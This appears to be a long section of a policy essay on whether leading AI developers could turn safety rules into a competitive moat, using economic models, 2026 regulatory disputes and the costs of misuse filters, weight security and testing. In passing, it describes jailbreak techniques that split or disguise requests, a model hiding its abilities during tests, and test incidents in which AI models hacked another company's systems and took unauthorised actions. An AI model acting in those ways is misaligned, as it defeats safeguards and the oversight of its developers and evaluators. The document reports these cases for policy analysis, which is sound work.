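The 1986 model assumes that the dominant firm completely controls whatever raises everyone's costs. This is a simplification in most industries, where a firm has to persuade a regulator first, but it is nearly true under a leading-practice requirement, because developer A in the earlier example binds B to E just by running its second model. Salop and Scheffman's condition then applies to A's choice of safeguard, so A has a competitive reason to adopt it if A's price can rise by more than its average cost.

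Companies have used their own conduct in this way even when regulators were free to ignore it. In the late 1980s, DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and its profit margins were low, but it was ahead in developing substitutes. A 1987 international agreement required production to fall by half. The next year DuPont volunteered to stop production altogether by 1999, and in 1990 governments tightened the agreement to a complete phase-out. The economist Thomas Lyon writes in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that DuPont's promise persuaded officials because it was evidence that the substitutes were feasible. DuPont gained more than any other company. Lyon still judged that the benefit to the ozone layer probably outweighed any loss of competition, so a rule can be good even if the leading company supports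 it for selfish reasons.

In June 1991 the oil company Unocal gave Californian regulators research showing that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply. That November the regulators adopted a standard that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not mentioned. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent, as Puller (2006) recounts in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. A leading AI developer with a patented filter could do the same, and would then earn money from the service that was supposed to make compliance easier for its rivals.

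A leading developer can also influence which safeguard the regulator considers strongest, because it holds most of the evidence about its own systems. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of American health and safety standards, describes how companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by strategically supplying scientific information.

The same requirement gives A reasons not to try a useful safeguard. Suppose the second model costs 1% of revenue, or $500 million a year for a leader with revenue of $50 billion, and A is unsure whether it works. Without the requirement, A could try it for a year and drop it if it failed. If the law binds every developer to whatever a leader *has adopted*, A could have to keep paying for it even then, along with everyone else. A cautious leader might never run the trial that would show whether the safeguard works.

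A may also lose a selling point if some customers choose it because its model is safer, since a rule that makes B equally safe removes their reason to pay more. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell modelled a market in which the higher-quality of two firms can commit to a quality level before the government sets a minimum. In their model, the firm's choice leads the regulator to set a weaker standard, and society ends up worse off.

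Firms that could comply cheaply may hide this for a similar reason. Maxwell, in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, argues that such a firm may do as little as the rest of its industry, because doing more would reveal its low costs and invite stricter enforcement. Carmakers may have behaved like this in the 1970s, when, according to analysts cited by Puller, their slow progress on cleaner engines delayed American emission standards for several years.

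A could also use the safeguard but keep it secret, since a regulator can't require other developers to adopt a safeguard it doesn't know about. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a model with a related result, in which an AI vendor makes its system just open enough to inspection to satisfy the customer's requirements, because further openness adds cost and makes penalties more likely. Independent audits would make it harder for A to hide a safeguard, but under a leading-practice requirement they would also give A more reason not to build it.

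### What decides between adopting and holding back

Puller put both incentives into one model. A regulator announces a standard, firms do research that makes compliance cheaper, and the regulator then revises the standard based on their progress. A firm that makes progress raises its rivals' costs by bringing on a stricter standard, but it also raises its own costs, which Puller calls the ratchet effect. Under a leading-practice requirement, the regulator's response is automatic, which should strengthen both effects.

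Whether leading firms hold back on research depends heavily on how many there are. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist did no research when the regulator could revise its standard. With two competing firms, research was nearly as high as when the regulator had promised not to revise it. Neither firm could safely hold back, because the other might move ahead and raise its costs. Frontier AI has several leaders, which favours adoption unless they agree among themselves to go slowly. A joint safety programme could serve as such an agreement, although it could equally be a sincere attempt to share good methods. Lyon describes how American chemical companies created a common code of conduct after the Bhopal disaster, partly to head off stricter laws.

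A leading developer gains little from making a safeguard compulsory if rivals can easily copy it. In Puller's two-firm example, research fell by half when 40% of each firm's progress leaked to the other, and to zero when 80% did. A leader would therefore gain more of an advantage from requiring a patented method, or one that depends on years of its private data, than from requiring a published filtering method that any competent engineer can reproduce. This is a drawback for the public, because leaders have the least strategic reason to develop the safeguards that would spread most easily.

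Whether a safeguard's cost is fixed or variable also matters. In the F/R + v example, the fixed programme costs each firm $100 million, while the filter costs the leader $500 million and the challenger only $5 million. A leader that wanted to burden its rivals would choose the programme, even if the filter prevented more harm. The filter would also fail Salop and Scheffman's test if it added the same amount to every firm's cost per customer, because in their formula the price always rises by less than the small firms' marginal cost does. A leader would need some other reason to adopt the filter, such as fear of lawsuits or real concern about misuse.

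Finally, the leader's incentive depends on whether the regulator may refuse to follow it. In Puller's model, the regulator cares about competition as well as pollution. When one firm's compliance costs were moderately higher than the other's, the regulator relaxed the standard to keep the market competitive, and the low-cost firm had almost no reason to do extra research. With a wider gap, the low-cost firm did much more research, and the regulator set a high standard even though this drove the other firm out of the market. With a very wide gap, the regulator gave up on the standard. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the equations chosen, so they cannot predict what AI companies will do. But a strict leading-practice requirement with no exception for cost would not let the regulator relax the standard, so a leader could count on its most expensive safeguard becoming law.

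## Whether leading developers use safety rules against their rivals

The objection's fourth premise is that leading AI developers influence the benchmark and can raise it to their advantage. There is strong evidence that they have influence, but much less that they use it to burden challengers, and most of that concerns one company, Anthropic. Leading developers have been trying to influence safety rules since at least 2023, and some of the rules they supported would suit them well. They have also opposed strict rules, and in 2026 they openly disagreed with each other about one.

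Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether it acts as a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would. Such a company would support expensive rules that it already met and want them to cover its closest competitors, though it might be willing to exempt tiny startups. It would also resist any rule that slowed only the leaders. A company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might support the same expensive rules, so support alone proves little. Cases where the two motives would lead to different behaviour provide better evidence.

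### How the accusation developed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Critics replied that licensing would protect OpenAI from smaller firms and freely available models. In autumn 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI startups, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Altman had told the senators, though, that new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

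Vice President JD Vance brought the suspicion into US government policy with his remark about a "massive incumbent" at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and of damaging startups in the process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted smaller firms. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because it sells to so many of them.

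The second part of that answer doesn't address the moat objection. The startups that buy from Anthropic mostly build products on its models, while the objection concerns rivals that train their own. Anthropic would lose nothing as a supplier if those rivals disappeared.

The charge became easier to make in June 2026, when Anthropic asked for stricter rules. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had so far mostly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. He now wanted mandatory outside testing of the most capable models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed. Developers of advanced models would also need strong security for their weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would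 accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, made that accusation, comparing the danger to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could pass it.

The requirement for weight security is the part of the proposal that best fits a strategy of raising rivals' costs, because its cost is mostly fixed and Anthropic already pays for a security programme. The power to block releases fits less well, since that month's export controls on two of its models gave Anthropic good reason to fear officials with such power. Amodei also asked for protections against political favouritism, which would help any developer that had fallen out with the administration.

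By August, Sacks was calling the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait a long time for approval while China ignored the rules. This is mainly an argument against regulation in general. It would become a moat argument if the wait hurt challengers more than leading developers, for example because a startup had to pay its staff for months without a product to sell.

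### Anthropic's claim that its proposals help challengers

Amodei gave his fullest answer in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He mentioned the exemptions in state laws and said Anthropic wanted the government to test frontier models more rigorously than models behind the frontier. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power.

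The exemptions for small companies are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a leader's closest competitors may well be too large to qualify. Lighter testing for models behind the frontier is better evidence, because it would help those competitors, and a company that was mainly trying to raise their costs would have no reason to suggest it.

California's vetoed SB 1047 points the same way. Amodei says that Anthropic objected to the bill's threshold because it was too low, so it wanted the bill to cover fewer of its competitors. This is his own account, and a higher threshold would still have covered the largest rivals. But if Anthropic had aimed to burden challengers, it would have had an obvious reason to want a lower threshold.

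### The dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
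2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is an obstacle to the second step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore wanted a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety without the discussion itself creating legal problems. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that his policy chief confirmed the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic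 and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

All these companies had a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing for share sales that could break records, although OpenAI had put its own off beyond 2026 while it worked on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An agreed slowdown could let the companies cut spending without risking a rival pulling ahead. Amodei made a similar point, writing that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

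The sharpest reply came from Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian challenger to the leading AI companies. On 13 September he published an essay subtitled "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". Gomez accepts that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but he complains that a few dominant companies want to write the standards for everyone, decide how fast the technology advances, and have competition law bent so that they can do it. He compares the plan with the privileges that regulators once gave to credit-rating agencies and carmakers.

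Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms firms and defence ministries, and it advertises versions that run on the customer's own machines. If a common standard required developers to monitor every conversation, Cohere might have to redesign these versions, whose selling point is isolation. Cohere would also gain customers if governments came to distrust Silicon Valley. His interest is about as strong as Amodei's, and it gives him a reason to call even a sensible standard a cartel.

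Other critics had no competing product. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but writes that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would drop them if they got in its way. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, so he has a professional commitment to strong antitrust law. But the article also sets out how companies could hold safety talks, so it opposes the exemption rather than the talks themselves. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also wants AI regulated but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the solution.

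These critics accept the objection's fourth premise but reject its fifth. They suspect leading developers of shaping the rules and conclude that the government should take more control. Karpf, for example, cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could hold AI companies liable much more aggressively than it does. A critic can therefore fully agree with Sacks about Anthropic's motives and still want stricter rules than Anthropic does.

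### What a slowdown would do to challengers

The second step of Amodei's plan combines common safety standards with a speed limit, and the two could affect challengers in opposite ways. The standards could burden challengers if a government later made compliance compulsory. The speed limit could help or hurt them, depending on whom it covers.

Suppose a leader's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and improves by 12 points a year, while a challenger's model scores 80 and improves by 10. With no limit on improvement, the 20-point gap grows by 2 points a year. If both are limited to 6 points a year, the gap stays at 20 for as long as the limit lasts. If the limit covers only the leader, the gap shrinks by 4 points a year and the challenger catches up after five years.

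A leader that wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for a limit on every developer. Amodei's reply to Baker describes a limit that would slow the best models but not those catching up. He is less clear in his September essay, where he writes about coordination among "frontier AI companies". That would leave out firms further behind, but he doesn't say whether the limit would apply to a challenger that reached the frontier while it was in force. If it did, it would start to protect whoever was ahead.

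An agreement that slowed only the leaders could still harm the public, because customers would wait longer for better models. Four consumers made this complaint in a lawsuit filed on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. As Stan points out, the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the companies' fears are fake. If the agreement exists, the harm is real, but it is the harm of a cartel rather than a regulatory moat. A moat hurts rivals that cannot meet a rule, whereas this agreement would leave challengers free to carry on, and they might gain the leaders' impatient customers.

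The lawsuit lends some support to the companies' claim that they needed legal protection, but lawyers disagree about how much. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer whose firm, V&E, could advise such companies, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room to work together than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption, while many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One of them warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. On the other side, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that American developers are not working together even to stop foreign rivals from copying their models, although they all have a strong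 interest in preventing it.

If guidance would be enough, companies that request a waiver are asking for more than they need. That is a reason to refuse the waiver, but it is weak evidence that they are plotting against challengers, because a cautious legal department would ask for the strongest protection available whatever the company's motives.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a joint body to set safety standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had earlier suggested an organisation like FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Amodei said he supported the idea.

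This plan could do more to confirm the fourth premise than anything else the leaders have proposed, because a standards body would let several of them choose the benchmark together. They could agree on safeguards they had all already paid for, and an official looking for a ready-made standard would probably start with theirs. They could instead agree on undemanding safeguards, so that none of them had to spend more.

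If the founders wanted to raise their rivals' costs, they would probably keep the votes to themselves, charge members high fees, and write standards that name particular systems. A body set up to spread good methods would be more likely to admit challengers, publish its methods, and accept any safeguard that works equally well. Giving firms like Cohere a vote would greatly weaken Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, which would otherwise be hard to answer even if every standard were technically sound.

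### When the labs opposed strict rules

Leading developers mostly haven't welcomed the strictest bills, as we would expect them to if they generally used safety rules against their rivals. OpenAI wrote a letter opposing SB 1047. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites this episode as evidence that even the most safety-minded lab resists regulation. Anthropic's critics have accused it both of resisting regulation and of using regulation to crush competitors. Both accusations could be true of different bills, but they can't both explain Anthropic's position on the same bill.

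Leading developers split publicly over a Massachusetts bill in the summer of 2026, with Anthropic backing it and OpenAI and Google opposing it. The bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country.

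Anthropic's support is what we would expect if it were following this strategy. The cost of regular evaluations is largely fixed, and Anthropic was already inclined to let evaluators in, as its commitment a few weeks later confirmed. Its employees also gave money to the politicians who were deciding on the bill. NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026) reported donations in August to the speaker of the state House and about $9,000 to the chairman of its budget committee. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) found that the total for Massachusetts candidates and committees had passed $64,000 by late October. The donations show that people at the company cared about Massachusetts politics, but they don't show why, since a sincere believer in the bill would have donated to the same people.

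The opposition of OpenAI and Google is harder to reconcile with the fourth premise. Both could pay for three evaluations a year more easily than any challenger. If complying with such a rule mainly hurts smaller firms, OpenAI and Google should have welcomed the bill. They may have expected the evaluations to delay their own releases or reveal problems they would have to fix, and thought they would lose more from this than they would gain from reduced competition. In that case the bill would have failed Salop and Scheffman's test for a rule that profits the leader.

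Another explanation is that OpenAI wanted a single national rule. In June it had published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision. A company can consistently oppose a state law on this ground and support a similar federal one. But in September, soon after opposing a bill that would have made independent evaluation compulsory, OpenAI promised to give evaluators employee-like access. A voluntary promise is easier to withdraw than a legal duty, and it puts no burden on challengers. In this case OpenAI seems to have preferred freedom of action to a rule that might have given it a moat.

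Anthropic might still have been trying to burden OpenAI and Google. That would be a contest among leaders, which is a different problem from the one raised in the objection. A rule that costs all three companies a tiny share of revenue wouldn't drive any of them out of the market. It could slow whichever one had the weakest safety practices, but that is roughly the purpose of a safety rule.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that a leaked copy of Anthropic's own draft legislation infuriated safety advocates in October. They thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company agreed to revise the draft. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted how unusual it was for the lab with the strongest reputation for safety to be on the defensive. If the advocates read the draft correctly,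 Anthropic had used its influence to protect itself from the government, which would be a step towards regulatory capture but not towards a moat against rivals.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

Research on AI companies' influence also suggests that weak rules are the more common worry. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. In 15 interviews they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10.

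Agenda-setting bears directly on leading-practice requirements because a regulator with few technical staff may adopt the vocabulary and measures in a leading developer's detailed safety framework without any lobbying. The study can't show how often this happens, because it relies on opinions from a small group and does not trace particular clauses back to particular companies. The interviews also took place well before Anthropic began asking for mandatory testing, so they describe a period when leading developers were asking for much less.

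Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), published in AI & Society, argues on theoretical grounds that AI safety regulation is vulnerable to capture. This is a good reason to watch for capture when designing a regulator, but it can't show whether a particular lab's proposal is an instance of it. That depends on what the proposal requires and who would have to pay for it.

A more direct test would compare the leaders' private lobbying on each bill with their public statements. It would record which clauses each company tried to add or remove, and whether those clauses would have raised challengers' costs more than its own. For example, if Anthropic had privately asked legislators to lower a threshold that it publicly wanted to raise, its defence would fail.

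### Why motive does not settle the matter

Even complete knowledge of why a developer proposed a rule would not show whether the rule was good. If Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators purely to embarrass its rivals, an evaluator who found that a model was hiding its abilities during tests would still have found something important, and the public would still be safer.

Karpf's most useful criticism of the evaluators is about who would pay them, and it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If Anthropic pays them as much as its own engineers, they depend on the company they are checking, but if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there. He points out that banks accept embedded supervisors because the government requires them to. Lawmakers could meet these objections to the design by funding the evaluators through a public body, whether or not Anthropic liked the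 result.

Safety rules can also shut out rivals when the developer supporting them is sincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and other companies feel pressure to copy it. Amodei asks new employees who say they joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He also wants Anthropic to publish its technical safety methods so that others can use them. Publishing makes compliance cheaper for challengers, which is the opposite of what a firm trying to raise their costs would do.

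But he adds that this race works better for the company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others. A developer that believes this has sincere reasons to stay ahead and to want its own practices made compulsory, however much they would cost a challenger.

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is some evidence of good faith, since a firm interested only in burdening others would be unlikely to slow itself down first. But under a leading-practice requirement, a regulator might treat the delay as a safeguard that every covered developer must match. Paying for idle staff and rented chips for six weeks would inconvenience Anthropic but might bankrupt a challenger with three months of cash left.

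## What the leading safeguards cost to build and run

The objection's second premise is that matching a leader's safeguards costs a lot, and that most of this cost is the same for small firms as for large ones. This poorly describes running a modern misuse filter, which now adds about 1% to Anthropic's computing costs. It better describes security engineers, specialist testing and round-the-clock monitoring, though developers publish very little about what they spend on these. Delay may endanger a challenger more than any of these expenses, because a firm with one main product and limited cash has little to fall back on while it waits.

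### The running cost of a misuse filter

Anthropic has published figures for two versions of its misuse filter, Constitutional Classifiers, which is software that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules, for example that its model Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons, and trains the classifiers on artificial examples based on those rules. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures do not include filters against hacking or other kinds of misuse.

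*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the original version of a defence against jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get round a model's safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about one in 260. The 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless query in 2,000.

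Computing is a variable cost, so it belongs to v in the formula F/R + v. If a developer spends half its revenue on the computing that serves its customers, the 2025 filter would cost it nearly 12% of revenue and the 2026 filter about 0.5%, whatever the firm's size. Even the 2025 filter would have been a strange way to build a moat, since a leader with $50 billion in revenue would have paid almost $6 billion a year for it.

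The 1% figure may be too low for some challengers. Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4, a large model that is expensive to run, and a classifier costs about the same per conversation whichever model it is used with. If a challenger's model costs a fifth as much to run, the same classifier adds about 5% to the running cost. The challenger could use a smaller classifier, but would then have to check that it catches as many attacks.

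Refusals can also reduce revenue, because a customer who gets no answer may go elsewhere. The average refusal rate is one in 2,000, but it could be higher for a company that sells mainly to biologists or chemists. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that one component of the new system flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

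Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't depend on the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues set up the older type of system again with new thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of real queries. The 2026 system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than that. A challenger could probably get much of the same benefit by carefully tuning a simpler filter.

### Why two checks can cost less than one

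Attackers had learned to split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical ingredients "food flavorings". Anthropic's original filter could miss these attacks because it examined questions and answers separately. Anthropic first replaced it with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The new classifier more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run.

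The saving came from adding a cheaper check before the thorough one. If the thorough check costs 3 units per conversation and the cheap one costs 1, checking 1,000 conversations thoroughly costs 3,000 units. Running the cheap check on all of them and the thorough check on only the most suspicious 10% costs 1,000 plus 300, or 1,300 units. The cheap check can raise many false alarms without annoying customers, because the thorough check decides whether to block a flagged conversation.

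Anthropic's two-stage system had roughly these proportions, with the cheap check accounting for about 77% of the cost. Further savings had to come mainly from that check, so Anthropic replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that checks for signs of harmful content in numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

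With the probe, the first check takes almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to the second check, so the total in the example falls to 55 × 3 = 165 units, about an eighth of what the two-stage system used before. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

The 3.5% computing overhead that their paper reports for the final system is a share of the older filter's overhead, not of the model's total computation. The older filter added 23.7%, so the new one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's "about 1%". On the same basis, the single thorough classifier would have added about 36%, and the two-stage system without the probe nearly 7%. These conversions are approximate because Anthropic tested the systems on different models.

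The final system was also the hardest to break. Testers found about 5 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts, compared with about 19 for the older type of filter. The strongest version was therefore the cheapest to run, which is evidence against the first premise's assumption that the strongest safeguard costs the most. In 2026, other developers would have needed far less computing to comply with a rule to match this system's performance than with a rule to copy the 2025 version.

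However, filters do not stay good enough as models improve. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A developer therefore has to keep paying for research, even if each resulting filter is cheap to run.

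### What it took to build the filter

The 1% leaves out the work of designing, training and attacking the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors, and it credits people separately for work on probes, classifiers, attack testing, monitoring and infrastructure. For the attack testing, known as red-teaming, Anthropic offered rewards for getting the model to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. Participants spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system, after making about 1.5 million attempts on the three earlier designs.

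Anthropic does not appear to have published what all this cost. If an hour of red-teaming costs $200, the final round would have cost about $350,000. If all 29 authors worked on the project full time for a year at $500,000 each, their time would have cost $14.5 million. That staff figure is probably too high, because several authors are managers who gave only part of their time, but the estimate also leaves out the computing used in development and the work on the original version. A reasonable guess for the total is roughly $15 million.

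This fixed cost is 0.03% of revenue for a leader with revenue of $50 billion, 1.5% for a challenger with $1 billion, and 30% for a startup with $50 million. Anthropic paid engineers to save on chips, which replaced a variable cost with a fixed one. That made the filter much cheaper overall, but the remaining cost falls more heavily on small firms relative to their revenue.

Most challengers would still be better off with the new design. If a developer spends half its revenue on serving customers, cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% saves about 11% of revenue. At any company with revenue above about $130 million, $15 million of engineering work would then pay for itself within a year. A smaller company might do better to run a crude filter, or to borrow or buy one.

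A challenger would not have to repeat all of Anthropic's research either. Cunningham and colleagues describe their design in detail, including how they combine the scores of the probe and the classifier. They also report that the probe needed only about a quarter of their training examples, and that adding more did not help. A competent team could skip the three earlier designs and the million and a half attacks on them.

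The probe is the cheapest part of the system to run, but it is hard to buy, so it is the part a challenger is most likely to have to build itself. It works on the internal activations of one particular model, so each developer needs its own, and an outside vendor can build one only if the developer gives it access to those activations. A classifier that reads only text is much easier to sell.

### Protecting model weights

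The usual starting point for weight security is a scale from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by which attackers a developer could keep out. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state that has made the developer a priority target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive helped write the RAND report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack.

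The only public price found for any of the security levels is for the highest, level 5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimated that building full-scale level 5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Hardly any challenger could survive if every developer had to pay that, but Nevo proposed that the government own the facilities and private partners help run them. The estimate also includes building entire AI data centres, which developers need anyway, so the extra cost of making them secure could be much lower.

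A leading-practice requirement would not demand level 5 until a leader had reached it. The speaker in *Security* guessed in 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of level 4. Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only level 2 even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Level 2 stops professional attackers looking for an easy target, but not criminal syndicates or insiders. Leaders had not built level 5, so a critic who quotes its price overstates what the requirement would have cost at the time.

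Level 5 may now be closer. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could already use proven technology to build data centres that protect models from the most capable states. One example is the data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. These centres would run finished models, though, so a developer would also have to protect the weights during training.

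No leading developer appears to publish what it pays to get from one security level to the next. Much of the cost is probably fixed, since a state that wants a model's weights will use equally skilled hackers whether the company is small or large. But some costs grow with the business. A popular model may run in many data centres, each with its own copy of the weights to protect, and a company with more employees has more people to vet.

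Security can also slow researchers down, which is why Thiergart and colleagues call for standards that preserve productivity. If researchers lose 2% of their working time to approvals and restricted machines, a lab with 2,000 researchers loses the work of 40 people and a lab with 100 loses the work of 2. This loss is proportional to the number of researchers, so it gives the leading lab no advantage.

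Nevo points out that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't puts itself at a disadvantage. This applies to careful challengers as well as careful leaders, so a challenger that already wants good security might prefer a rule that makes everyone pay for it, even if its own share of the cost is larger.

### Safety staff and testing

Recent staff transfers give some idea of how much a leading company spends on safeguards. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it later moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

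If these groups don't overlap, they total at least 250 people. Assuming each person costs $500,000 a year, including salary, shares and equipment, the total is $125 million a year. This is only a guess, and it leaves out everyone who was already doing such work. It is close to the $100 million fixed programme in the earlier example, which suggests that the example was realistic for a leading developer.

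The cost to Anthropic could be higher than $125 million. Several of the people moving are senior leaders from the teams that build its models, and what they would otherwise have built may be worth more than their pay. A challenger might find such transfers even harder. If it has 500 technical staff, moving 250 people would take half of them, and it probably can't hire that many security specialists quickly at any price.

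Some tasks need a minimum number of people, however small the company is. OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that are meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, allowing for holidays. That would cost $2.5 million a year on the same assumption. A small developer could save the money by letting the automatic pause last until morning, but it would lose a night's work whenever there was a false alarm overnight.

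The cost of testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to estimate because developers publish their results more readily than their costs. In a hypothetical uplift study, paying 200 participants $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $400,000, and laboratory space and expert supervision could multiply that. These figures suggest that a challenger with revenue in the hundreds of millions could afford one study. A full set of tests in biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomous behaviour, repeated for every major model, would be a much bigger burden.

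Tests of hacking ability can also be dangerous. In summer 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system to block attempts to escape from a test.

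A developer that wants to test a model's hacking ability safely therefore needs some of the isolation and monitoring that weight security requires. A company that does both the testing and the weight security can use the same controls for each, which lowers its total cost. Testing costs more for a company that publishes its weights and would otherwise have no reason to build those controls.

Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, who now include METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Apart from the price of the audits, having outside evaluators in the company takes up the time of staff, who have to explain systems and answer questions.

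### Delay as a cost

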